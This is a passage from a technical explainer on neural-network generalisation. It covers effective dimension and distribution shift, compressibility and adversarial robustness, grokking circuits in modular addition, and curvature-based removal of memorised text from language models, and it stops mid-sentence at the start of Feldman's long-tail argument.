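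A more important objection for robustness to distribution shift is that the theory's standard results assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, and the LLC measures only changes that affect the loss on that distribution. Suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$ but $x_2$ is always zero in training. One model has weights of 1 and 1, and another has weights of 1 and 10. The weight on $x_2$ has no effect on the training loss, so both models have an LLC of 1/2 and the same Hessian. If $x_2$ has a variance of 1 after the shift, the first model makes no error and the second has a mean squared error of 81.

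Likewise, if the training data for the addition task include only sums below 113, weights that affect only larger sums have no effect on the LLC.

*You Are What You Eat* supports the LLC with theory and with examples such as Carroll's transformers. It does not report a correlation between the LLC and OOD performance across a pool of models. The 50 BERT models would be good for testing this, because their performance varies so much more after the shift than before it.

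## Low-dimensional features and compressible weights

Sharpness and the LLC describe how the loss responds to changes in the weights. Researchers can also measure complexity in the features a network computes from its inputs. An image classifier turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, which its last layer uses to pick a class. The list may have hundreds of entries, but if they rise and fall together, a few numbers would hold almost the same information.

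A common formula for effective dimension, the number of directions in which these vectors vary appreciably, is the participation ratio. Let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of the vectors' covariance matrix, which are the variances along its main directions. The participation ratio is then

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Eigenvalues of (1, 1, 1, 1) give 16/4 = 4. Eigenvalues of (9, 1, 0, 0) give 100/82, or about 1.2, because 90% of the variance lies along one direction.

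Evidence suggests that networks with low-dimensional features cope worse with one kind of distribution shift. This is the opposite of what we would expect if simpler networks are more robust and a low effective dimension counts as simple.

### Testing features on new classes

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, trained image networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and tested how useful the networks' features were for other classes. They used two optimisers and several architectures, including ResNets and VGGs of different depths. They ran each combination of architecture and optimiser 48 times, covering four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random seeds. All the networks had more than 99% training accuracy and between 88% and 95% test accuracy.

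The researchers then froze each network's features and trained a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on them. The probe had to recognise either the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, none of which are in CIFAR-10, or classes from ImageNet. The researchers measured OOD performance by the probe's accuracy on test images.

Here, the network gets a new output layer trained on examples of the new classes, so it does badly mainly when its features lack the information those classes require. When a shift instead keeps the labels and changes the inputs, the network has to use its original output layer, which may depend on a shortcut.

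Networks with nearly the same ID accuracy differed widely in OOD performance. Those with a lower participation ratio, averaged over the training classes, tended to do worse. This held across architectures, network sizes, optimisers and both sets of new classes. ID accuracy and simple statistics, such as the share of features that were active, correlated weakly and inconsistently with OOD performance. Geometric measures taken from the training images worked about as well as those from test images, so an engineer could calculate them before seeing any new class.

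The participation ratio treats all variation alike, whether or not it matters for telling classes apart. Chou and colleagues therefore also used measures from a theory of linear classification. Picture each class as a cloud of feature vectors, and project the clouds onto a random space with fewer dimensions. The critical number, $N_{crit}$, is the smallest number of dimensions at which a flat boundary still separates the clouds at least half the time. The theory gives

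$$N_{crit} = \frac{P\,D_{eff}}{\Psi_{eff}\,(1 + R_{eff}^{-2})}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of classes and $R_{eff}$ is the spread of a cloud relative to its centre. The task-relevant dimension, $D_{eff}$, gives more weight to the points that matter most for the boundary. The utility, $\Psi_{eff}$, lies between 0 and 1 and is low when a network has compressed its clouds without making them much easier to separate.

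For two classes with a dimension of 10, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9, the formula gives $N_{crit} = 20/1.8$, or about 11. If only the dimension changes, falling to 5, $N_{crit}$ falls to about 6, so the classes are easier to separate. Compression therefore helps with the original task. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, had already found that class clouds become easier to separate as a network learns useful features.

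On the new classes, however, networks with lower $D_{eff}$ and lower utility did worse. Chou and colleagues suggest that these networks had overspecialised, relying on a small set of features suited to the ten training classes. They did not test this by changing the dimension directly, so the evidence is correlational.

The comparison makes sense only among trained networks with similar ID accuracy, because untrained networks have a very high effective dimension and generalise badly. The pattern also did not extend to corrupted CIFAR-10 images, such as those with added noise or fog, where the classes and the output layer stayed the same. ID accuracy was the best predictor there, although it did not always work.

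### Two releases of ImageNet weights

Chou and colleagues applied their measures to 20 architectures from PyTorch. Each comes with an older and a newer set of trained weights, and the newer set is more accurate on ImageNet. They predicted that the set with both higher $D_{eff}$ and higher utility would have better features for nine other data sets, and made no prediction when the differences were within the margin of error.

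Three of the architectures show how varied the results were:

| Architecture | Release | $D_{eff}$ | ImageNet accuracy | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet-Y (1.6GF) | Older | 11.06 | 77.95% | 53.89% | 42.75% |
| | Newer | 8.60 | 80.88% | 40.58% | 25.86% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Older | 9.19 | 78.47% | 42.34% | 27.64% |
| | Newer | 10.59 | 81.60% | 47.50% | 28.03% |
| ViT-H/14 | Older | 9.89 | 85.71% | 85.48% | 46.91% |
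| | Newer | 8.32 | 88.55% | 88.88% | 55.17% |

The prediction was right for RegNet and Wide ResNet on both data sets and wrong for ViT-H/14 on both. Overall, it was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the release with the higher ImageNet accuracy gave the right answer only 37% of the time across all 20 architectures.

That contrast makes the geometric measures look more informative than they were. ImageNet accuracy is always higher for the newer release, while the older release usually had better features for the other data sets. Based on the paper's accuracies, always choosing the older release would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The measures' remaining advantage of seven comparisons over that rule comes entirely from Wide ResNet, the only architecture in this group for which the measures pointed to the newer release. The CIFAR-10 experiment is better evidence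 because it varied the training settings systematically.

Other geometric measures and combinations of them were right between 62% and 76% of the time, so $D_{eff}$ and utility are not special. The newer weights' disadvantage mostly disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights on flowers or cars instead of only a new output layer. Both releases then reached similar accuracy, although the older one sometimes learned faster.

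Whether higher dimension goes with higher accuracy depends on which models are compared. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, across 52 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, effective dimension at the output correlated positively with accuracy (0.75 after controlling for model capacity). But in most of the PyTorch pairs, the more accurate release had the lower dimension.

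### Specialisation in the last layers

If features become specialised for the training classes, the effect should be greatest near the output. In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. They trained linear probes on each layer for 11 data sets, including sketches, flowers and corrupted photographs. The further a data set seemed to be from the pretraining data, the worse the last layers did compared with the middle ones. After they fine-tuned the network on a data set, the last layers did best on it.

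They also compared positions within each layer. One part of a transformer layer expands each vector to four times its length, applies a nonlinear function and then compresses it back to its original length. On sketches, the best probe after the nonlinear function reached 34.9% accuracy, compared with 28.5% for the best probe after the compression. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the best probe after the compression was more accurate, at 90.0% compared with 85.3%.

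Vector length cannot be the whole explanation. A longer vector gives a probe more numbers to use, but the vector just before the nonlinear function is equally long, and the best probe there reached only 31.1% on sketches. Odonnat and colleagues did not measure effective dimension, so their result supports the idea of specialised features more than any particular formula.

### Large learning rates and shortcuts

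Compression looks much better when the shift breaks a shortcut. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studies the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In one of its data sets, each image contains two handwritten digits. The dimmer digit determines the label, and the brighter one agrees with that label in 97.5% of the training images. In the test images, the brighter digit is unrelated to the label.

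The researchers trained most of their networks to 100% training accuracy at a range of learning rates. To measure compressibility, they deleted whole neurons to remove 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of each network, then added up the shares of test accuracy that remained at each level. Larger learning rates gave networks that were both more compressible and more accurate on the test images. The networks' feature vectors also became more compressible, and the classes were further apart in feature space. The results were similar on several other data sets with shortcuts and on architectures up to a Swin Transformer, a larger network trained on photographs of faces.

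Barsbey and colleagues attribute the gain in robustness to the few training examples that contradict the shortcut. Early in training, a network follows the shortcut and gets these examples wrong. A large learning rate makes the weights grow quickly, so the network becomes confident in its wrong answers. The loss is large on these confident mistakes and close to zero on confident right answers.

Suppose one example in 40 contradicts the shortcut, there are two classes, and the network always follows the shortcut. The one wrong answer contributes about 10% of the total loss if the network gives each of its answers a probability of 73%, and about 95% if it gives each a probability of 99.3%. In the second case, most of the pressure on the weights comes from the example the shortcut gets wrong. With a small learning rate this pressure is weaker, and the network can keep the shortcut and memorise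 the exceptions.

In the experiments, test accuracy rose with these examples' peak share of the loss during training, as the explanation predicts. But the explanation does not involve compressibility. The learning rate may cause robustness and compressibility separately, in which case compressing a network by other means would not make it more robust.

A large learning rate is not always better. Among the fine-tuned versions of CLIP that Andriushchenko and colleagues compared, low learning rates improved performance on sketches.

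### Pruning and image frequency

Pruning makes a network smaller by removing some of its weights, so it tests compression more directly. In 2022, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that its effect on robustness depended on the pruning method, the architecture and the kind of corruption. Corruptions can be described by their frequency. A change in brightness is low-frequency because it varies slowly across an image, while random noise in individual pixels is high-frequency.

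One family of methods selects a subnetwork from the random starting weights of a larger network. Some CIFAR-10 networks pruned this way gained effective robustness to high-frequency corruptions. Across these networks, accuracy on brightened images rose with ID accuracy, at an average slope of 0.97 on rescaled axes. On images with random pixel noise the slope was −1.16, so networks with higher ID accuracy tended to do worse. The fit was much weaker for noise (average $R^2$ of 0.47) than for brightness (0.97).

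To look for an explanation, the researchers used Fourier analysis, which represents an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests), and the phases contain most of the information about edges and shapes. The researchers changed one image's amplitudes or phases towards another's in 100 steps and measured how abruptly a model's predictions changed.

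Across 33 versions of CLIP, abrupt changes in response to altered phases strongly predicted low OOD accuracy. On artistic renditions, this measure had an $R^2$ of 0.93, compared with 0.31 for ID accuracy. But the 33 versions were blends of the pretrained and fine-tuned weights of just three networks, so they were not independent tests. Among the other ImageNet models, ID accuracy was the better predictor on artistic renditions, with an $R^2$ of 0.60 compared with 0.36 for the phase measure.

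For the pruned networks, each measure explained less than half of the variation in accuracy on noisy images. The training data made a clearer difference. The average $R^2$ between ID accuracy and accuracy on noisy images was 0.94 for networks trained on images with similar noise added, compared with 0.23 for networks trained on clean images.

### Compressible weights under attack

Compressible weights can also make a network easier to attack. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which a few neurons or a few directions dominate each layer. Removing the rest compresses the layer. But the dominant directions may amplify small changes to the input, and an attacker can look for the changes they amplify most.

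A layer's singular values are the factors by which its weight matrix stretches inputs along different directions. Suppose a layer has 100 of them and their squares add up to 100. If every singular value is 1, the layer does not amplify any change. If one is 10 and the others are 0, the layer is as compressible as possible, and it amplifies a change in the dominant direction tenfold.

Barsbey and colleagues derive a general bound. For a matrix $W$ with $h$ singular values, let $\lVert W\rVert_2$ be the largest one and $\lVert W\rVert_F$ the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose the top $k$ make up a share $1-\epsilon$ of the sum of all the singular values, and the $k$th is $1-\beta$ times the largest. Then

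$$\lVert W\rVert_2 \le \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\,\lVert W\rVert_F.$$

The bound holds because the top $k$ singular values add up to at least $k(1-\beta)\lVert W\rVert_2$ and also to $1-\epsilon$ times the sum of all the singular values, and that total is at most $\sqrt{h}\,\lVert W\rVert_F$. In the example, the bound is 1 for the even layer, which is exact, and 100 for the compressible one, which is ten times too high. It therefore gives the right direction of the effect but can overstate its size.

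The bound also depends on $\lVert W\rVert_F$, the overall size of the weights. A compressible layer is more sensitive than an even layer with the same norm, but a method that also shrinks the weights could cancel this effect. Barsbey and colleagues cite work by Feng and others (2025) in which moderate sparsity improved robustness and excessive sparsity reduced it.

In their own experiments, the more compressible networks were more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, whether the compressibility came from regularisation, the architecture or the training process. The weakness persisted under adversarial training and after transfer to new tasks.

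### What the network discards

These results are compatible because they concern different shifts. Suppose images vary independently in shape, colour, texture and background, and a network's original task is to identify the shape. The network can represent each property with one feature of variance 1 or discard it.

| Features kept | Participation ratio | Colours change, original task | New output layer, task is to identify the background |
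|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 4 | Does worse if its output layer relies on colour | Can succeed |
| Shape only | 1 | Unaffected | Can only guess |
| Colour only | 1 | Fails | Can only guess |

Discarding a nuisance feature helps when the shift changes that feature, as in the experiments with large learning rates. A network does worse if it has discarded a feature that a new task requires, which probably explains the poor results on new classes. The participation ratio is 1 for both the shape-only and the colour-only network, so it cannot show which of the two fails when colour changes.

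Adversarial perturbations are a separate problem because they exploit the features that remain. Even the shape-only network is vulnerable if a tiny change to the pixels can greatly change its shape feature.

Low-dimensional features can go with reliance on a shortcut, as they do in the network that Addepalli and colleagues trained to tell 1s from 5s. If we treat its 26 colour features as exact copies of one property, its 4 shape features as exact copies of a second, independent property, and its last two features as independent of everything else, all with variance 1, the nonzero eigenvalues are 26, 4, 1 and 1. The participation ratio is then about 1.5, and the dominant direction is colour, which stopped predicting the label when the colours became random.

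## How memorising and generalising circuits form

If a network is small enough, researchers can work out directly what it computes, which they can't learn from the participation ratio. Nanda and colleagues did this for a network trained on addition modulo 113, then tracked the circuit through training.

### The circuit for modular addition

Their transformer has a single layer. It takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit. Its prediction is the answer with the highest logit.

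The trained network first turns each number $a$ into an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number. It represents the angle by its sine and cosine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. When $k = 14$, adding 1 to a number moves its point by about 44.6 degrees, and adding 113 moves it exactly 14 full turns, back to where it started. So 150 and 37 share a point, and the network needs no separate step to take the remainder.

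Next, the network adds the two angles. If $A = w_k a$ and $B = w_k b$, its middle part does this with the standard trigonometric identities

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B,$$
$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B.$$

Finally, it compares the total with every possible answer $c$. The logit for $c$ is approximately

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are positive weights. A cosine is never more than 1, and all of these equal 1 when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113. For 100 and 50, that happens at $c = 37$.

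The network used five values of $k$, called its key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With $k = 14$ alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

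Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation, which means removing part of a computation to see what changes. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%, so the other components were slightly harming performance. When they removed the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) through which the last layer receives the result, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

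### Three phases of training

The same ablations show when the circuit forms. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits, so it falls as the generalising circuit becomes able to solve the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed from the logits, and it is low when the network can answer these pairs from memory.

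| Phase | Epochs (passes through the training data) | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network therefore contains both circuits for thousands of epochs. During the second phase, it gradually shifts from the memorising circuit to the generalising one while training loss stays low. Test accuracy stays poor, probably because the memorising circuit still produces large, wrong logits for pairs outside the training set. Accuracy on these pairs jumps only during cleanup, when weight decay removes most of what the network had memorised.

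It is not obvious why training builds a second circuit when the first already gets every training pair right. *Hypothesis* (Pope, 2022), a forum post that predates this analysis, suggested that a general circuit comes to dominate because more of the training examples strengthen it. Only one example strengthens a circuit that stores a single answer, and updates from the others tend to erode it. Pope expected narrow circuits to merge into broader ones step by step. Rohin Shah replied that most networks probably learn this way, but that grokking is a special case in which there is nothing useful between storing the answers and implementing the whole rule.

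### Circuit efficiency

Shah later helped to develop a more precise explanation with Varma and colleagues. Their networks minimise

$$L = L_{fit} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $L_{fit}$ measures how well the network predicts the training labels, $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the norm of all the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of weight decay. Even when every training answer is right, larger logits still reduce $L_{fit}$, but they usually take larger weights, which weight decay penalises.

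A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm. Suppose the generalising circuit needs a norm of 20 to produce a logit of 10 for the right answers, and the memorising circuit needs a norm of 30. The weight penalty, half the squared norm, is then 200 for the generalising circuit and 450 for the memorising one. The network can keep the same logits and lower its total loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one.

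A memorising circuit needs a larger weight norm as the training set grows, because it almost never predicts a new pair correctly until it has stored the answer, which takes extra weight. A generalising circuit already predicts every new pair correctly, so it doesn't need to change. In the example, the memorising circuit might need a norm of 10 for 500 pairs, 20 for 1,500 and 30 for 4,000, while the generalising circuit needs 20 in every case. The two are then equally efficient at 1,500 pairs, the critical dataset size, and weight decay favours memorisation on any smaller dataset.

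To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks that contained essentially one kind of circuit. They produced pure memorisers by training on random labels, which no rule could predict. For generalisers, they used large training sets and kept the networks whose logits came almost entirely from the trigonometric computation. At a given logit size, memorisers needed a larger norm as the training set grew, while the norm generalisers needed did not change. Efficiency varied considerably with the random starting weights, and the best memorisers were more efficient than some generalisers.

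The delay depends on learning speed as well as efficiency. In a simple simulation with one adjustable strength for each circuit, test loss fell late only when the generalising circuit was both more efficient and slower to learn. When the two circuits learned at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss. When the generalising circuit was less efficient, test loss never fell.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

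The theory predicts that if a network has learned the rule and then continues training on fewer pairs than the critical size, it will go back to memorising, even though every remaining pair still fits the rule. Varma and colleagues called this ungrokking, and nobody had tested for it before.

They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they reached 100% accuracy, then continued on subsets of between 390 and 1,494 pairs. On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. As the subsets got smaller, test accuracy dropped sharply at the same subset size whatever the strength of weight decay. The theory also predicts this, because the critical size depends on which circuit needs less weight, not on how heavily training penalises weight. Networks also ungrokked on other modular arithmetic tasks and on tasks that combine permutations.

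This is stronger evidence for the theory than ordinary grokking is, because the theory predicted it and most other explanations of grokking did not. It also means that a network can lose a general rule when its training set shrinks, even if it never sees a counterexample.

Near the critical size, neither circuit has a clear advantage, and a network might end up with a mixture of both. To test this, the researchers trained ten networks at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. In at least six of the 200 networks, test accuracy rose late in training and finished at a middling level, with one reaching 83%. The researchers called this semi-grokking. Others stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before improving. A network with 1,532 training pairs spent about 10 million epochs at roughly 55%, then rose to 100% as its weight norm dropped, perhaps because it had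 found a more efficient version of the rule.

However, the critical size can vary for the same task. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, while networks that had already learned the rule ended at the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an oversimplified concept, since the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns.

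Their explanation also depends on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without regularisation, but other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, though more weakly than weight decay does. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) proposes a broader condition that does not involve weight norm. Under this proposal, grokking can occur when complex solutions with low error are easy to reach from the usual starting point, simple ones are hard to reach, and the search favours both low error and low complexity. The condition also covers models other than neural networks, but it assumes that the simplest solutions generalise better.

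### Complexity during grokking

If the generalising circuit is simpler, a network's description length should fall when the circuit takes over. Compressing the weights file does not show this clearly, because most of the file is random detail left over from the starting weights and training. The paper version of *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* first removes this detail by rounding the weights and replacing each weight matrix with a simpler approximation, as coarsely as possible while keeping the training loss within a fixed tolerance. A standard compression program then shrinks the result. The final size is an upper limit on the network's description length, and it is 30 to 40 times smaller than with ordinary compression.

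Researchers at the University of Oxford measured the complexity of transformers as they learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. In networks with regularisation, complexity rose during memorisation and fell as test accuracy improved. Networks without regularisation never generalised, and their complexity rose and stayed high.

The paper also explains why a smaller weight norm does not guarantee a simpler network. A weight with maximum size $\lambda$ and precision $\delta$ can hold $\log_2(\lambda/\delta)$ bits. A weight that can go up to 8 in steps of 1 therefore holds 3 bits, as does one that can go up to 0.8 in steps of 0.1. Weight decay limits the size of the weights but not their precision, so the network can still store as much information in smaller weights by using finer steps.

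The researchers therefore added random noise to the weights during training, which destroys fine detail, and penalised the effective rank of each weight matrix. Effective rank measures how many directions a matrix really uses. If $\bar\sigma_i$ is the share of each singular value in their total, it is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \bar\sigma_i\log\bar\sigma_i\right).$$

The effective rank is 4 for a matrix with four equal singular values and 1 for a matrix with only one nonzero singular value. Together with weight decay, these two changes produced more compressible networks than weight decay alone. The effective rank of these networks fell as they generalised, while unregularised networks stayed near full rank.

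Even so, the networks were too complex for a standard guarantee about ID error to apply. If $K$ is the description length of the network and $n$ the number of training examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is now a chance of failure, the error rate exceeds the training error by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K + 2\log K + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The addition networks trained on about 2,550 pairs, so $K$ would have to be below roughly 5,100 bits to bring this margin under 1. A table of the training answers alone takes about 17,400 bits. None of the networks was simple enough, although those with the extra regularisation came closest. The fall in complexity is a good sign that a network has moved from memorising to generalising on this task, but it does not yet give a useful limit on the network's errors, even without a distribution shift.

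### Corrupted labels

In ordinary grokking, the memorising and generalising circuits are hard to tell apart because they give the same answer to every training pair. Their answers differ on mislabelled pairs. For example, if 100 + 50 is labelled 40 in the training set, a network can output 40 only by memorising that example, since the rule (addition modulo 113) gives 37.

In one experiment in *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks on half of all the pairs in modular addition, with 35% of the training labels randomised. Without regularisation, the networks fitted nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and also gave the correct answer for nearly all unseen pairs. With enough weight decay, they matched only about 65% of the training labels, because they gave the correct sum for the examples with randomised labels.

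To find the neurons responsible, the researchers used the fact that the rule relies on waves. They split each neuron's weights into frequencies with amplitudes $\tilde u_i$ and calculated

$$\mathrm{IPR} = \frac{\sum_i |\tilde u_i|^4}{\left(\sum_i |\tilde u_i|^2\right)^2}.$$

This measure is the reciprocal of the participation ratio, with the squared amplitudes in place of the eigenvalues. It is high when one frequency dominates and, for addition modulo 97, falls to 1/97 when the weights are spread evenly over all frequencies. In networks that both memorised and generalised, the neurons formed two groups, one with high values and one with low.

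Pruning showed that the groups of neurons have different functions. When the researchers removed neurons with the lowest values first, accuracy on the corrupted labels fell while test accuracy stayed high. When they removed those with the highest values first, test accuracy fell while accuracy on the corrupted labels stayed high. Each computation survived damage to the other, which is much better evidence for two circuits than a difference in appearance.

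Different kinds of regularisation suppress memorisation in different ways. With weight decay or dropout (which switches off random neurons during training), nearly all the neurons ended up with high values. Batch normalisation, which rescales the neurons' outputs, left the memorising neurons in place but reduced their output. Two networks can therefore give the same answers even though only one still contains a memorising circuit.

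The same neurons can also support both memorising and generalising. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks with up to 80% of the training labels wrong. Even at 80%, the correct label is much more common than any particular wrong one, since 20% of examples have the right answer and the rest are spread over 112 wrong answers, or about 0.7% each. The networks' test accuracy suffered badly, but it became nearly perfect when the researchers kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron. The removed frequencies could still reproduce most of the wrong labels.

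These networks had learned the rule, but memorised answers masked its effect on their output, so low test accuracy is poor evidence that a network lacks a generalising circuit. Liu and Lu also tried dividing the networks by neuron, which improved test accuracy much less. Each neuron seems to contribute to both computations, at different frequencies. Doshi and colleagues tested their hypothesis on networks whose neurons square their inputs, while Liu and Lu mostly used the more common ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. This choice of function may explain some of the difference in their results. Separating the frequencies requires knowing that the rule uses waves, and researchers seldom know that much about a rule in advance.

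### Recited text in language models

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for memorisation with a method that does not require a list of key frequencies, which nobody has for a language model. They studied two OLMo-2 language models, with about 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, and an image classifier with 86 million.

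The method uses the curvature of the loss, which is what sharpness measures. When Merullo and colleagues averaged over many examples, they found memorisation in directions of low curvature, even though the loss on a single memorised example tends to be sharp, because a small change to the right weights makes the network forget it.

Suppose that each of 1,000 memorised passages depends on its own direction in the weights, which has a curvature of 100 on that passage and zero on the others. Averaged over all the passages, the curvature of each direction is 0.1. A direction that all 1,000 passages use, with a curvature of 1 on each, has an average curvature of 1. On any one passage, the shared direction is 100 times flatter than the passage's own direction, but on average it is ten times sharper.

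To estimate the average curvature for a weight matrix $W$, the researchers recorded the activations $a$ entering it and the gradients $g$ of the loss at its output, over about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words). They used the approximation

$$F_W \approx \mathrm{E}[gg^{\top}] \otimes \mathrm{E}[aa^{\top}],$$

in which $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. This lets them split $W$ into components, each pairing an eigenvector of the first matrix with an eigenvector of the second. The curvature of a component is roughly the product of the two eigenvalues. In three late layers of the larger language model, they kept the sharpest components, up to 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

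In the recitation test, each model was given the first 64 tokens of a memorised passage from its training data and had to produce the next 48 exactly. The required ending was shorter for famous quotations. The table shows how often each model recited the text exactly.

| Model | Training passages, before | Training passages, after | Quotations, before | Quotations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 99.9% | 3.4% | 99.9% | 16.1% |
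| 1 billion parameters | 98.5% | 2.8% | 98.5% | 27.7% |

A rival method, which uses examples of memorised text to learn what to delete, did about as well on training passages but left 60% of the quotations intact in the larger model. In that model, deleting components by the size of their singular values, without measuring curvature, worked almost as well as Merullo and colleagues' method, with 3.0% and 17.5%. The result supports a separation between recitation and more widely used computation, but curvature is not the only way to find it.

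The edit made the larger model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. Merullo and colleagues also warn that memorised passages may come back after further training.

The image classifier is a closer comparison with the addition networks, because the researchers had randomised 10% of its training labels. Before the edit, it gave 81.6% of the mislabelled images the wrong label from training and 10.5% their true label. After the edit, those figures were 3.5% and 66.5%. Accuracy on ordinary test images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. As in the addition networks, removing the memorised answers let the network use what it had learned from the other examples.

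### Arithmetic and facts

Language models do many things that are neither recitation nor pure reasoning. Merullo and colleagues tested the edited 7-billion-parameter model on several kinds of task:

| Task | Accuracy as a share of the original model's |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
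| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

The damage to arithmetic was quite specific. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original and reached the same final sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260. On a set of difficult exam questions, accuracy in mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy in computer science stayed at about 26%.

The model may have memorised common sums, but the same damage could occur if it had a real circuit for addition. If only one passage in 1,000 contains a sum, a direction with a curvature of 100 on that passage and zero elsewhere has an average curvature of 0.1, the same as the memorised directions in the earlier example. Average curvature depends on how many inputs use a computation as well as how much each relies on it, so a rule that the model rarely uses can have the same average curvature as a stored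 answer. Merullo and colleagues accept that the components they deleted may include precise, sophisticated structure.

The addition networks avoid this ambiguity because every training example is a sum, so a circuit for addition helps with all of them. In a language model, the same circuit would help with only a small part of the training data. To decide whether the language model had a rule for arithmetic, researchers would have to examine the circuit itself, as Nanda and colleagues did, or test the model on sums it could not have memorised.

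A model has to store facts such as Paris being the capital of France, because no rule would let it work them out. But such a fact is useful in many sentences, and a model can combine it with others to answer a question in two steps, whereas a memorised passage is useful only when the same words come up again. Consistent with this, accuracy after the edit changed by only a few points on common relations, such as a country and its largest city, but fell by 78% of its original value on one of the rarest, a company and its chief executive.

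Arithmetic and factual recall therefore do not fit neatly into the two categories from modular addition. Varma and colleagues argue that grokking is sharp because the task has only two groups of circuits, inefficient memorising ones and efficient generalising ones. They had expected language models to differ, because a language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and they expected these to vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. Efficiency is also harder to define in a language model, because no single circuit gets all the training data right.

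## How the two kinds of circuit handle unfamiliar inputs

A memorising circuit and a generalising circuit usually give the same answer on a training example. Their robustness can differ only on other inputs, and which circuit does better depends on why the input is surprising.

For example, a network that produces the past tenses of English verbs could store each verb with its past tense, or it could use the rule of adding "-ed".

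| Verb | Why it is surprising | Stored answers | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| abscond | Rare, but in the training data | Right | Right |
| livestream | New | No entry | Right |
| go | Exception, in the training data | Right | Wrong ("goed") |
| forsake | Exception, not in the training data | No entry | Wrong ("forsaked") |

Both kinds of circuit can handle rare inputs correctly, but the generalising circuit learns more from each example. Suppose only one training pair in modular addition contained 57, and that pair was 57 + 3 = 60. A memorising circuit would add one entry to its table. A network that already represents the other numbers as points on a circle could in principle find the angle for 57 by subtracting the angle for 3 from the angle for 60, and then answer all 225 pairs that contain 57.

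The network had no such pair to learn from, so it could not place 57 on the circle. A rule therefore extends to a new input only if the network represents that input in the form the rule uses.

Unlike a lookup table, a memorising circuit in a real network can also apply what it has stored to similar inputs. A circuit that has stored "went" as the past tense of "go" might get "underwent" right as well, because "undergo" resembles "go". The best-known argument that memorisation helps is based on this effect.

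### The long-tail argument

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class of data as a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, include many species, seen close up, in foliage or in the sky. A few subpopulations are common and a long tail are rare, so many appear only once in a training set. If a network can't predict such an example's label from the rest of the data, it can fit the example only by memorising it.

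Memorising the only training example from a subpopulation is worthwhile if that subpopulation has a frequency of around $1/n$, because similar cases will then turn up in use. If the subpopulation is far rarer, memorising the example gains almost nothing. A learner can't tell from one example which of these is true, so to achieve the lowest error it has to memorise the useless outliers along with the useful rare cases.

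Feldman proved that each such example a learner fails to fit raises its expected error above the best achievable error by at least

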